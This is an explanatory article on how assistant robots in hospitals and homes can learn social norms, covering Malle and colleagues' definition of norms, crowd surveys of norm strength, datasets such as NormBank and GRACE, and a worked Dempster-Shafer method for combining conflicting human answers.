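# Learning social norms for assistant robots from human feedback

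## What is a social norm, and what would a robot have to learn about it?

A social norm is an informal rule about how to behave in a particular kind of situation, such as joining the back of a queue or keeping quiet in a library. Members of a community expect each other to follow these rules, and mostly do. An assistant robot in a home, hospital or care facility has to follow the norms of the people there. Because these norms are usually unwritten, the robot has to learn many of them from those people. Research on this problem draws on psychology and philosophy for its account of norms and on computer science for its learning methods.

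Diligent Robotics has already placed its Moxi robot, which does routine tasks for nurses, in more than 25 US hospitals, according to The Robot Report in August 2026. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) uses a nurse-assistant robot as its running example. A supervising nurse tells the robot to deliver Ms. Jones' medication to her room.

The order leaves out most of what the robot needs to know. If the drug is a painkiller, the robot may first have to ask the chief physician for permission to pick it up. At the door, it should ask to come in, wait for an answer and introduce itself. *5 years after the Kahn's etiquette-based medicine* (Castelnuovo, 2013) reprints Kahn's bedside checklist for doctors, which opens with these steps. Inside the room, the robot should keep its voice down but answer if Ms. Jones asks something, and it should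 leave her things alone.

Some of these rules matter more than others. Marin, Gasparino and Puggina (2018), in *The perception of territory and personal space invasion among hospitalized patients*, asked 300 patients in a Brazilian public hospital to rate intrusions by staff from 1 to 7. The paper labels the top of the scale "extremely pleasant" but treats high scores as greater intrusion, and only the second reading makes sense of the answers. A nurse turning on the light at night to treat the next patient scored 4.59 on average, entering without knocking 4.75, and going through the patient's drawer without permission 5.07. Changing a patient's clothes without putting up the screen scored 6.13. The small gaps among the first three probably mean little, but the last scored much higher. The sample was 93% women, most of them in maternity rooms, so patients in another ward might well rank the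 intrusions differently.

The rules can also differ between units of the same hospital. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) recounts a study in which Mutlu and Forlizzi found that staff in one unit welcomed a delivery robot while staff in another resented it, depending on their workload and how often it interrupted them.

### The definition and its parts

Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not perform an action in a given context. They add two conditions. Enough members of the community must demand of each other, to some degree, that they follow the instruction, and enough must in fact follow it. In symbols, a norm N is a list of five things:

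N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

In the rule about knocking, S is the community, here the staff and patients of one ward. C is the context, in which the robot stands at the closed door of an occupied room. A is the action, knocking. D is the deontic operator (logicians use "deontic" for matters of duty and permission), which marks the rule as a prescription, a prohibition or a permission. The subscript f is the norm strength, or the force behind the rule. P is the prevalence, the share of the community that actually knocks.

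Malle and colleagues favour treating D as a continuous scale from −1 for the strictest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strictest prescriptions, whereas many logicians have given it only two or three values. The earlier *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) uses a scale from 0 to 1 with permissions at 0.5, so a strength of 0.9 on that scale equals +0.8 on the −1 to +1 scale. Ordinary language supports the grading. In four studies reported in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle found that people consistently rank "frowned upon" below "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" below "forbidden".

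The demand condition separates norms from preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it of anyone else, so it is a widespread preference. Queuing for the coffee is a norm because people do it and expect it of each other. The context condition separates norms from values. People can act on values such as loyalty, fairness and dignity in many ways and in many settings. "Knock before you enter a patient's room" is a norm because it prescribes one action in one setting, though the reason for it may be respect for the patient's dignity.

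The condition that people actually follow the rule is more debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes two well-known accounts that omit it. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on people believing that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to conform. For Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, a norm exists in a group when a significant proportion of its members hold the matching attitude and a significant proportion know this, even if nobody complies. They would therefore still count a rule that everyone endorses but few people follow as a norm. Under the definition of Malle and colleagues, whether it is a norm depends on how many followers are "enough", and they give no figure.

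### Strength, prevalence and confidence

Knocking on hospital doors is such a rule. *Observation tool to measure patient-centered behaviors on rounds* (Sharp, Williams and colleagues, 2022) reports on 448 visits to patients, recorded by an observer who joined morning rounds at one Baltimore hospital. The standard medical teams knocked before entering 38.4% of the time. A team in the same service that followed a curriculum in patient-centred care knocked 78.6% of the time, although the curriculum gave no specific guidance on knocking. All the teams knew they were being observed, so their usual rates may be lower. Faculty members who saw the results were very surprised at how low the rates were.

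A robot on that service would have to keep three numbers apart.

Strength is how firmly the community demands the behaviour. Kahn's checklist tells doctors to ask permission and wait for the answer, which suggests a strong prescription, perhaps +0.8. Prevalence is how many people comply, which is about 0.38 on the standard teams. Confidence is how well the robot's evidence supports the belief that the norm holds. One way to express it is an uncertainty interval, which runs from 0 to 1 when the robot has no evidence. If one nurse tells the robot "you must always knock", the interval might shrink to between 0.3 and 1. If fifty more colleagues agree, it might shrink to between 0.9 and 0.98. All these figures are illustrative except the observed 0.38. The colleagues' agreement makes the robot more confident that the norm holds, but doesn't change the norm's strength or prevalence.

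A robot that mixed up these numbers would behave oddly. If it followed prevalence, it would knock at about two doors in five, although nobody on the ward wants that. If it mistook confidence for strength, it would treat a trivial custom as strictly as a safety rule because it had seen the custom a thousand times.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz expect that people generally obey strong norms more often. As a first approximation, they treat the strength of a norm's demand as a linear function of its prevalence and other factors, such as how serious the consequences are. But they also describe two ways prevalence and demand can diverge. When norms change, demand can stay strong after compliance has begun to fall, and many people can follow a weak norm if doing so benefits them. A robot may therefore use prevalence as weak evidence of a norm's strength.

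Low prevalence can also be a sign that people do not care very much. In *Exploring person‐centred fundamental nursing care in hospital wards*, an ethnography of several sites, observers often saw nurses walk straight in on patients who were washing, dressing or using the toilet, and the patients did not seem bothered. They may have given up objecting, or the demand for privacy from nurses may have been weak there, and an observer cannot tell which without asking someone.

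Researchers have not always distinguished the three numbers either. The 2019 paper describes a proposal that defines prevalence as the uncertainty around the estimate of demand. The 2020 paper makes prevalence a separate part of the definition and allows an interval around both strength and prevalence. The later version is better because a robot can be quite certain that only 38% of people knock.

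### The norm base

A robot needs somewhere to keep what it learns. Malle and colleagues call this store a norm base and picture it as a cube, with contexts along one edge, actions along another and strengths along the third. Each norm ties one action to one context with one strength. Laid flat, a corner of the medication robot's norm base might look like this, with invented values:

| Context | Keep quiet | Answer the patient | Announce yourself | Open the bedside drawer |
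|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0 | | | |
| Patient's room | +0.6 | | | −0.8 |
| Patient's room, patient asks a question | | +0.7 | | −0.8 |
| Patient's room, delivering medication | +0.3 | | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Each row lists the norms for one context. A zero means the robot may take the action or not. An empty cell means the robot treats the action as irrelevant in that context and spends no effort on it. "Be quiet" and "announce yourself" seem to contradict each other until the robot splits "patient's room" into more specific contexts. Much of norm learning consists of finding such splits.

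The robot also has to recognise which row it is in, which depends on the place, the time of day, the event, the other people's roles and the robot's own role. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shared kitchen with one clean mug and two holding leftover coffee. With the same mugs in front of the robot, "Can you pass me a mug?" means the clean one if the speaker wants a drink, but might mean a dirty one if people are clearing up after an event.

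Malle, Bello and Scheutz list six properties of human norms that a robot's store of norms must accommodate. Norms come in several types, depend on context, vary in prevalence, and make demands of different strengths. When two norms conflict, people use those strengths to decide which one to follow. Norms are also connected in some structure, plausibly a network with a core of strong or widely shared rules and a periphery of weaker ones. The types matter when the robot plans. A prescription gives it a goal, a permission lets it continue with a goal it already has, and a prohibition makes it stop.

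### How a robot chooses: states, rewards and policies

Storing norms does not yet make a robot act on them. The standard model of choice in this field is the Markov decision process. It has four ingredients:

- a set of states the world can be in, such as "robot outside the closed door" or "medication delivered";
- a set of actions, such as knocking or entering;
- a transition function, Pr(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
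- a reward function, R_a(s, s′), which assigns a number to each such step.

A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. If it does not know the rewards or the probabilities, it can use reinforcement learning, which means estimating them by acting and observing what follows. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the robot can ignore how it got there.

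Suppose a designer gives the robot 100 points for delivering the medication and takes off one point per second. Crossing the room takes 5 seconds, and knocking and waiting for an answer takes another 10. Walking straight in earns 95 points and knocking first earns 85, so the best policy is not to knock. Because the reward favors this behavior, more training would only make the robot more consistent about entering Ms. Jones's room without knocking.

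Malle and colleagues see this as a general limitation of the plain model, in which an action's value comes only from the change of state it produces. Both routes end in the same state, "medication delivered". Norms give value to the action itself, even when the robot has never seen it bring any benefit. They also depend on what other people have customarily done, which the current state leaves out. Including all that history would make the number of states unmanageably large. A designer therefore has to add something to the model, such as a penalty for each violation that grows with the norm's strength.

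### Why a rulebook fails, and why watching is not enough

The table is too big to fill in before the robot arrives. Malle and colleagues would start with a dozen or so broad contexts. Adding five yes-or-no features (patient alone, patient asleep, doctor present, visitor present, night-time) turns twelve contexts into 384. With a hundred possible actions, that makes 38,400 cells. Most would stay empty, but someone has to know which ones. The prohibitions alone could never all be listed, because there is no limit to the things one should not do in a sickroom. The entries may also need to change in the next ward, or in the same ward after a few years.

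The other shortcut is to let the robot learn by watching people. This works for some prescriptions: a newcomer to a cafeteria learns from the other diners whether to clear the table. It works badly for prohibitions, because people obey them by not doing something, which gives the robot nothing to observe. On a well-behaved ward, the robot will never see a nurse go through a patient's drawer without asking or juggle in the hallway, so it cannot tell which is forbidden and which just never came up.

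The behavior a robot observes can also mislead it. Beachgoers queue at the ice-cream stand and then eat what they bought. Both behaviors are common, but only queuing is a norm. A robot in a classroom might see that the teacher behaves differently from all the students and conclude that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.

Malle, Bello and Scheutz name two further kinds of evidence that help with this: the consequences of an action, and people's approval or disapproval of it. Waiting in line inconveniences the person who waits and benefits others, which suggests a norm. A sanction, meaning a visible sign of disapproval after a violation, reveals a prohibition directly, and its intensity gives some indication of the norm's strength. But somebody has to break the rule first, so people express disapproval less often in communities that keep their rules well. Many sanctions are also subtle.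 *Reading the Room* (2026) lists silence, avoidance and withdrawal of cooperation among the usual signals, and reports that language models find it especially hard to learn arbitrary rules just by observing them.

That leaves feedback that people give on purpose. If the robot is about to open Ms. Jones' door, a nurse can give an instruction that names the right action, such as "knock first". If it has already gone in, she can give evaluative feedback, such as a low score or "no, that was wrong", but the robot then has to work out what would have been better. Adults seldom need to tell each other such things, so unprompted instruction is rare in daily life and somebody has to arrange for it.

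Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore recommend a hybrid in which designers give the robot a starting set of norms, and people in the community then correct and extend it. The researchers would not let a robot learn what patients will tolerate by trial and error on a real ward. It could make its mistakes in a virtual world instead, although they warn that building such a world may be as hard as building in the norms from the start.

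## How can a crowd show which norms hold in a place, and how strong they are?

A crowd is one cheap source for a robot's starting set of norms. Malle and colleagues showed people a place and asked about its rules in two ways. In norm generation, people write down whatever rules come to mind. In norm detection, they see one candidate rule at a time and answer yes or no. People seem divided about many rules in norm generation but accept the same rules almost unanimously in norm detection.

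### Naming the rules of a place

For the generation study, 80 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each looked at pictures of four everyday scenes from a set of eight that included a library, a beach, a restaurant and a public restroom. Before each picture, they read a sentence describing the role to imagine, because a waiter and a customer follow different rules in the same restaurant. They then had 60 seconds to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other group, "not allowed to do here". Two assistants merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book", and the researchers took the ten most common norms of each type for each scene.

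That gave 80 prescriptions, 70 of which (87.5%) each belonged to only one scene. Of the 80 prohibitions, only 37 (46%) did. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) describes what looks like the same study with a third group, who listed permissions. It reports 39 unique prohibitions (48.8%) instead of 37, which hardly changes the result.

People also thought of fewer prohibitions than prescriptions (4.95 per scene against 6.37) and agreed on them less. On average, 37% of people named any given top-ten prescription, and 27% named any given top-ten prohibition. These differences remained when the researchers repeated the study with 120 people per norm type and replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", since people may process the negation in "not allowed" more slowly. The researchers also asked some people what the pictures brought to mind. For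 the restaurant, only one of the ten leading prescriptions matched those associations, so the original task probably elicited rules and not just word associations.

The 2021 paper's explanation is that a place brings prescriptions to mind because people who walk in need to know what to do there. A prohibition is useful only once somebody is considering the forbidden action. For example, some beaches need an explicit rule against nudity because others permit it, but nobody thinks to mention that murder is forbidden on every beach. This creates a problem for robot designers, since a robot may consider actions that would never occur to a person, and people leave out some of the prohibitions it most needs.

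### Offering people rules to accept or reject

In the detection study, 100 people saw four scenes with 14 actions each. For each scene, seven actions were "local" (people in the first study had often named them for that scene), and seven were borrowed from the lists for other scenes. About 92% or 93% of people accepted the local prescriptions, depending on the wording of the question, and 48% to 52% accepted the borrowed ones. Average acceptance of prohibitions was between 70% and 82%, whether they were local or borrowed. People took about 1.1 seconds to accept a local prescription, about 1.3 or 1.4 for a borrowed one, and about 1.4 to 1.5 for a prohibition of either kind.

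The 2021 paper reports a larger version, with 322 people left after exclusions, and the pattern held:

| Norm type | "Yes" to local | "Yes" to borrowed | Time to accept local | Time to accept borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

The researchers have no ready explanation for why local prohibitions took longer than borrowed ones. In a follow-up with new scenes, the two took equally long.

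They also argue that people have trouble telling local prohibitions from ones borrowed from other scenes. Their evidence is d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic that is 0 when people cannot tell two groups apart. It was 1.44 for prescriptions and 0.50 for prohibitions. This argument is weaker than it looks, because d′ counts every "yes" to a borrowed rule as a mistake, and some borrowed rules, such as one against littering, may well hold in both scenes. The slow reaction times are better evidence that people have to look prohibitions up one by one.

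The library example shows why the two methods give different estimates of consensus. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) asked people to list what they are allowed to do in a library. Reading came up in 84% of the lists, sitting in 47% and being quiet in only 32%. When other people saw the seven leading actions one at a time, an average of 99% agreed that each was allowed. Agreement was higher because people can recognise far more allowed actions than they can recall. Those who left "being quiet" off their lists had a minute to fill an empty box and thought of other things first; they had not rejected it.

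Detection probably overstates agreement a little. Saying yes is easy, and people also accepted half of the borrowed prescriptions. The 2021 researchers also dropped 17 participants who had said yes to five or fewer of the 28 local actions, because they judged that these people had misunderstood the task or weren't cooperating. Including them would lower overall acceptance of local norms from 94% to roughly 90%, which is still very high.

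Neither percentage measures how strong a norm is. In the generation task, being quiet in a library scored far below reading, although quiet is close to compulsory in most libraries and nobody demands that visitors read. A ban on murder would score near zero in the same task. A "yes" in the detection task doesn't show that people demand the behavior either. One sample question is "Are you supposed to do this here?" followed by "swimming". People at a beach might well say yes, but nobody scolds a beachgoer for not swimming.

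The 2020 paper treats the share of people who say "yes" as an index of prevalence, which is also misleading. The share measures how many people think a rule applies, not how often they follow it. The Baltimore doctors who knocked at 38% of doors might all have said that one is supposed to knock. A high share of "yes" answers does give the robot confidence that the norm exists.

For a robot, detection still looks like the better method. Designers know which actions their robot can perform, so they can ask about each one, including those that no one would think to forbid. At a second and a half per answer, one person could judge a hundred actions in a dozen broad contexts in half an hour. Adding five yes-or-no features to the contexts would raise the number of judgments to 38,400 and the time to 16 hours, so designers would have to divide the work among several people or choose which contexts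 to ask about.

### From words to numbers

To measure a norm's strength, researchers can ask people which word fits the action, for example "frowned upon" or "forbidden". In the last of Malle's four studies of such words, 190 people imagined that someone was teaching them the norms of a community they had just joined. They ranked eight words, then rated how strongly the community wants an action, or tries to deter it, when somebody calls it "expected" or "barred". The scale ran from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). On average, one person's judgments correlated with the group's at between 0.74 and 0.83.

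Malle kept the words that people clearly told apart in both tasks, which left five levels on each side. As an illustration, one can place them on the scale from −1 to +1 by dividing the mean rating by 11 and adding a minus sign for prohibitions, though Malle did not propose this conversion.

| Prescription | Mean rating | Strength | Prohibition | Mean rating | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
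| suggested | 5.36 | +0.49 | frowned upon | 4.25 | −0.39 |
| encouraged | 6.31 | +0.57 | objectionable | 5.89 | −0.54 |
| called for | 7.31 | +0.66 | unacceptable | 7.31 | −0.66 |
| expected | 8.87 | +0.81 | barred | 9.47 | −0.86 |
| required | 10.30 | +0.94 | forbidden | 10.58 | −0.96 |

(The printed confidence interval for "frowned upon", 3.94 to 5.08, is centred on 4.51 and not on 4.25, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. The difference would move the strength by about 0.02.)

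Suppose ten nurses judge whether the medication robot may open a patient's bedside drawer without asking. Five choose "forbidden", three "unacceptable" and two "frowned upon". Averaging the labels' values gives (5 × −0.96 + 3 × −0.66 + 2 × −0.39) / 10, or about −0.76, a strong prohibition that can be entered directly into the robot's norm base.

Suppose the question is whether to knock when the patient is asleep. Five nurses say "expected", and the other five say "unacceptable" because knocking would wake the patient. The average is just above 0, which the robot would interpret as a permission, although no nurse chose that answer. Combining conflicting answers requires a better algorithm than averaging.

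Even when people agree, the numbers are less exact than they look. Malle does not know whether the steps between words are equal, for example whether "encouraged" exceeds "suggested" by as much as "called for" exceeds "encouraged". The order of the words is much more reliable than the distances between them. Comparing prescriptions with prohibitions is also a problem for the robot. "Called for" and "unacceptable" both scored 7.31, but different people rated them in answer to different questions, so nothing in the data shows that the two should exactly balance.

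People also rated the words without a particular action in mind. Malle leaves open whether "unacceptable" means the same thing for a rude remark as for an injury. Malle and colleagues suggest using the words in the generation and detection tasks, which seems the obvious next step.

### Collecting norms in bulk

Eight scenes are far too few for a working robot. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of about 155,000 norms for 129 kinds of setting. US-based online workers received a setting and a behavior, and described the circumstances in which that behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. This reverses the usual method of showing people a context and asking for its rules. Spitting at a dentist's office, for instance, is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or a patient who is checking in. The language model GPT-3 had suggested many of the roles and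 behaviors beforehand.

This method is good at finding the distinctions between contexts that a norm base needs. For example, a waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. A robot that learned the first two rules separately would get the third wrong.

NormBank's labels are less useful. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" as required by duty or anticipated with high probability, which merges what people demand with what they usually do. Queuing for ice cream and eating it would get the same label. There are only three labels, so they don't grade how strong a norm is. When other people checked a sample, they judged only 55% of the annotated situations correct. Some of these disagreements came from differences in background. One worker marked honoring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as normal, while another,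 who apparently did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues say that nobody should use NormBank for advice on how to behave, and copying it unchecked into a robot would go against that warning.

Researchers can also observe norms at work without asking about them. Abrams and colleagues gave 210 people short written scenes in which someone asks a robot for an object. In one, a person cooking says "hand me the spatula". The robot can see a clean spatula that belongs to the speaker, a dirty one for common use on the counter and another dirty one in the sink. The request fits all three, but anyone who thinks people should cook with clean tools will pick the first. Participants ticked every object the speaker might mean.

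The researchers wrote 120 such scenes and kept 51, in which the object they expected won or tied for the most votes. Their own guesses about what the norm would make people choose therefore failed in more than half of the scenes, which is a good argument for asking a crowd. In the 51 that remained, the answers came out like this:

| Norm | Answers | Only the expected object | Expected object and others | κ |
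|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve with clean items | 145 | 58.6% | 33.1% | 0.22 |
| Clean what is dirty | 88 | 48.9% | 34.1% | 0.17 |
| Cook with clean tools | 57 | 57.9% | 24.6% | 0.07 |
| Do not serve with decorative items | 17 | 52.9% | 29.4% | −0.11 |
| Do not clean what someone is using | 17 | 64.7% | 23.5% | −0.11 |
| When cleaning, deal with hazards first | 35 | 37.1% | 42.9% | 0.03 |
| In general, deal with hazards first | 29 | 41.4% | 34.5% | −0.07 |
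| When tidying, hazards before dirty items | 27 | 37.0% | 44.4% | −0.06 |
| In a library, dirty items on the floor before books | 45 | 31.1% | 40.0% | −0.01 |

The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when people agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The values are very low, partly because of how kappa corrects for chance. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, chance alone predicts very high agreement, so the observed agreement has little room to exceed it. For example, about 92% of answers about serving included the expected clean item. The percentages are easier to interpret, and they are lowest for the rules about priorities, where many people ticked the hazard and something else as well. Someone who sees a broken plate and a dirty cup may want both cleared away. The rows with 17 answers are weak evidence either way.

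### From pictures of people to robots on a ward

For the Mechanical Turk studies, the researchers chose eight public scenes that were familiar and clearly different from each other. The rooms of a hospital ward look much more alike, and a photograph often leaves out what matters, such as whether the patient has just fallen asleep. A photograph also captures only one moment, so it cannot show whether the robot has already knocked. Malle and colleagues would add nursing manuals, training materials and interviews to the surveys, aiming only for a first draft of the norm base.

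The workers are not the people on the ward either. In the first study, their average age was 35, and 82% were white. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms and found that the ratings differed between societies. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had relaxed overall but tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviors. A norm base from an online crowd may therefore be wrong for the place where the robot works, and it will go out of date.

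Those studies were not about robots. Patients might accept a nurse who comes in quietly at night to check on them but be frightened by a machine that does the same. Researchers can address this by asking about robots directly. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020) describes a simulated living room in which the researchers could vary the people, animals and music around a robot, which is hard to do in a controlled way in a real room. They asked about most of the robot's actions in two versions, one carried out within a circle around the robot and the other in the direction of an arrow.

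According to *GRACE* (2024), the resulting collection has 750 scenes and 11,050 annotations that score the robot's actions from 1 to 5 for social appropriateness. An extended version covers three robots, with 1,000 scenes each. Karpinski, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Context*, combine it with 3,000 scenes from five office spaces, because starting a conversation may be fine in a crowded living room but disruptive in a meeting.

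These ratings concern the right kind of agent, but they measure how appropriate an action is, not how strong the norm is. A top score for carrying drinks could mean that the robot may do it or that it should, and a designer would have to ask a second question to find out which.

Open Roboethics Institute's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* describes a delivery robot and a person who both need an elevator but cannot ride together for safety reasons. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) reports a survey in which eight people ranked the robot's four options in twelve versions of this situation. The robot could let the person go first, stand there and do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain its errand and ask whether the person was in a hurry. The versions differed in whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair, whether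 the person was waiting or already inside, and whether the robot's mail was urgent.

The top-ranked option overall depended only on whether the mail was urgent. With urgent mail, respondents preferred the robot to explain and ask, and they thought doing nothing was worst. With ordinary mail, they preferred it to give way and thought refusing was worst. These preferences held even for the wheelchair user. The researchers then trained a PR2, a large two-armed research robot, by rewarding it most for the top-ranked option in each situation and penalising it most for the bottom-ranked one.

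Eight people are too few to settle anything, but the survey's design is good for finding which features of a context matter. For the best and worst options, the twelve situations reduced to two, so a robot using this result could ignore much of what it observes. However, the rankings only put the four options in order, without showing whether the best is acceptable or just the least bad. The top-ranked option for urgent mail also leaves a hard case unresolved, because the survey did not ask what the robot should do if the person answers, "Yes, I'm in a hurry too."

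## How does a robot combine conflicting answers into one norm?

If five nurses say the robot should knock when a patient is asleep and five say it must not, averaging their answers hides the disagreement. A robot can preserve the disagreement by treating "should knock", "must not knock" and "may knock" as separate candidate norms and recording how well the evidence supports each. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) presents an algorithm that does this using Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence.

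### Belief, plausibility and the gap between them

In Dempster-Shafer theory, the robot divides one unit of belief among the possible answers to a question. Each portion is called a mass. Unlike an ordinary probability, a mass can go to a set of answers without being split among them.

Suppose a nurse says that talking is allowed in the corridor at night, and the robot trusts that statement to degree 0.7. The robot assigns a mass of 0.7 to "allowed" and the other 0.3 to the set "allowed or not allowed", which favors neither answer. It assigns nothing to "not allowed" alone, because doubt about a witness is not evidence for the opposite claim. Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, treats a witness in a criminal case the same way. Testimony that a woman left the building puts some mass on the female suspects and the rest on all the suspects together.

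The belief in a claim, Bel, is the total mass on answers that imply it, which is 0.7 for "allowed". The plausibility, Pl, is 1 minus the belief in the opposite claim, here 1 − 0 = 1. The uncertainty interval runs from belief to plausibility, so the interval for "allowed" is [0.7, 1]. An interval of [0, 1] means complete ignorance, [1, 1] means certainty that the claim is true, and [0, 0] means certainty that it is false.

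Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle attach such an interval to each norm:

N = D_C^[α, β] A

C, A and D are the context, the action and the deontic operator, as before. The lower bound α is the belief that the norm holds, and β is its plausibility. In the library example, the prescription to be quiet has the interval [0.9, 1], so the evidence strongly supports it. The prohibition on talking has [0.3, 0.6], which means the evidence is mixed and incomplete. A prescription to talk has [0, 0.3], so there is fairly strong evidence against it.

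With the ten nurses, the prescription to knock and the prohibition on knocking would each have an interval around 0.5. The robot could then detect that the nurses disagree.

### The update, worked by hand

The algorithm starts every norm at [0, 1] and goes through the answers one person at a time. After each person, it computes

new α = p1 × old α + p2 × Bel(N | d)

new β = p1 × old β + p2 × Pl(N | d)

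Here d stands for the new person's answers. The weight p1 sets how much the robot keeps of what it had already learned, and p2 sets how much the new answers count. Neither weight is negative, and they add up to 1. Bel(N | d) and Pl(N | d) are the belief and plausibility of the norm N given the new answers.

To find these last two values, the algorithm treats each person's answers as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per action. Fourteen actions allow 2^14, or 16,384, different strings. It then calculates

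Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

where N ∩ d covers the cases in which the person's string is right and the norm holds, and d \ N covers those in which the string is right and the norm does not hold. If the person said yes to this norm, the second group is empty and the fraction equals 1. If the person said no, the first group is empty and the fraction equals 0. The plausibility comes out the same. A definite yes therefore contributes 1 to both lines of the update, and a definite no contributes 0.

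If p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, a yes raises α from 0 to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves β at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. If the next person says no, α drops to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and β drops to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

| Answers | Start | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, then no | [0, 1] | [0.1, 1] | [0.09, 0.9] |
| No, then yes | [0, 1] | [0, 0.9] | [0.1, 0.91] |

The two orders give slightly different results because each update shrinks the influence of all earlier answers, so the latest one counts most.

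Every definite answer multiplies the width of the interval by p1, whether or not people agree. With p1 = 0.9, the width is 0.35 after ten answers and 0.04 after thirty. Agreement affects only where the interval lies. For example, ten yeses give [0.65, 1] and ten noes give [0, 0.35].

Fixed weights therefore make the robot overconfident. After fifty answers the interval is only 0.005 wide, but the last ten answers carry about 65% of the weight. On a ward split evenly between yes and no, the interval would typically lie about 0.11 from the true share of 0.5, which is many times its width.

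Shrinking weights remove the order effect. If the robot sets p2 to 1/2 for the first answer, 1/3 for the second, 1/4 for the third and so on, every answer ends up counting equally. After n answers, k of them yes, the interval is

[k / (n + 1), (k + 1) / (n + 1)]

With shrinking weights, one yes and one no give [0.33, 0.67] in either order. The robot's initial ignorance counts as one extra person who has not yet answered, so the interval runs from the share of yes answers if that person says no to the share if they say yes. But a robot with a thousand old answers would barely adjust when a ward changed its rules. Fixed weights let the robot forget old answers, so a designer might start with shrinking weights and stop shrinking them at some minimum.

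The order effect seems to appear in real data. *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms* (Wen, Siddiqui and Williams, 2020) used the same algorithm to learn what people mean by polite requests such as "Can you get some noodles?" When the listener was a waiter, 43.2% of answers accepted that the speaker wanted the waiter to buy the noodles, and the same share accepted that the speaker was hinting at being hungry. Yet the algorithm produced an interval of [0.343, 0.610] for the first meaning and [0.308, 0.576] for the second. The same people had judged both meanings, so the order of their answers probably explains the difference.

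Wen and colleagues had the robot adopt only norms whose interval was centred above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 let through 115 norms, and 0.81 let through six. The norms with the most detailed contexts could not have passed the stricter threshold even if everyone had agreed on them, because they had only 17 to 20 answers each. Intervals were about 0.27 wide for norms with around 37 answers and 0.08 wide for those with 74. At that rate of shrinkage, 20 unanimous yeses would leave an interval of roughly [0.5, 1], with its centre at 0.75.

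### The library and the boardroom

Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle tested the algorithm on permissions in a library and a boardroom, using answers from a norm-detection survey of 360 people. They had data on reading, listening, talking and walking for both rooms, on using computers only for the library, and on drinking only for the boardroom.

While moving from the library into the boardroom, two simulated agents received the answers as if from watching people. Agent 1 always had correct information about which room it was in. Agent 2's location was uncertain near the doorway, so its observations there counted partly towards both rooms.

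| Permission | Share saying yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers, library | 95% | [0.60, 0.96] | [0.36, 0.98] |
| Using computers, boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |
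| Drinking, library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |
| Drinking, boardroom | 72% | [0.44, 0.81] | [0.44, 0.81] |

Agent 1's intervals always contained the share of people who said yes, and they stayed at [0, 1] where it had no data. A system that stored only one number would have had to put something like 0.5 there, the same value it would give a norm that divides people evenly.

The centre of an interval is a poor estimate of the share, though. Everyone allowed talking in the boardroom, but the centre of Agent 1's interval is only 0.81, because the remaining ignorance pulls it towards 0.5. Dividing the lower bound by 1 minus the interval's width gives a better estimate. For talking in the library, this gives 0.27 / 0.63, or 43%, against an actual 42%.

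Agent 2's results are more worrying because it was more confident than Agent 1 and also less accurate. Its intervals for talking and walking are narrower than Agent 1's, since it used the doorway observations twice, and all four miss the actual share. A narrow interval means that the robot has processed a lot of data, but the data may belong to another room. This could happen often on a hospital ward, where the rooms look alike.

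The opposite happens for using computers in the library, where Agent 2's interval is much wider than Agent 1's, probably because the boardroom data included nothing about computers. A blank answer counts as 0 in the lower bound and 1 in the upper bound, so with p2 = 0.1 it would widen [0.4, 0.6] to [0.36, 0.64]. Skipping a question does not make earlier answers less informative, so the robot should leave blanks out of the update.

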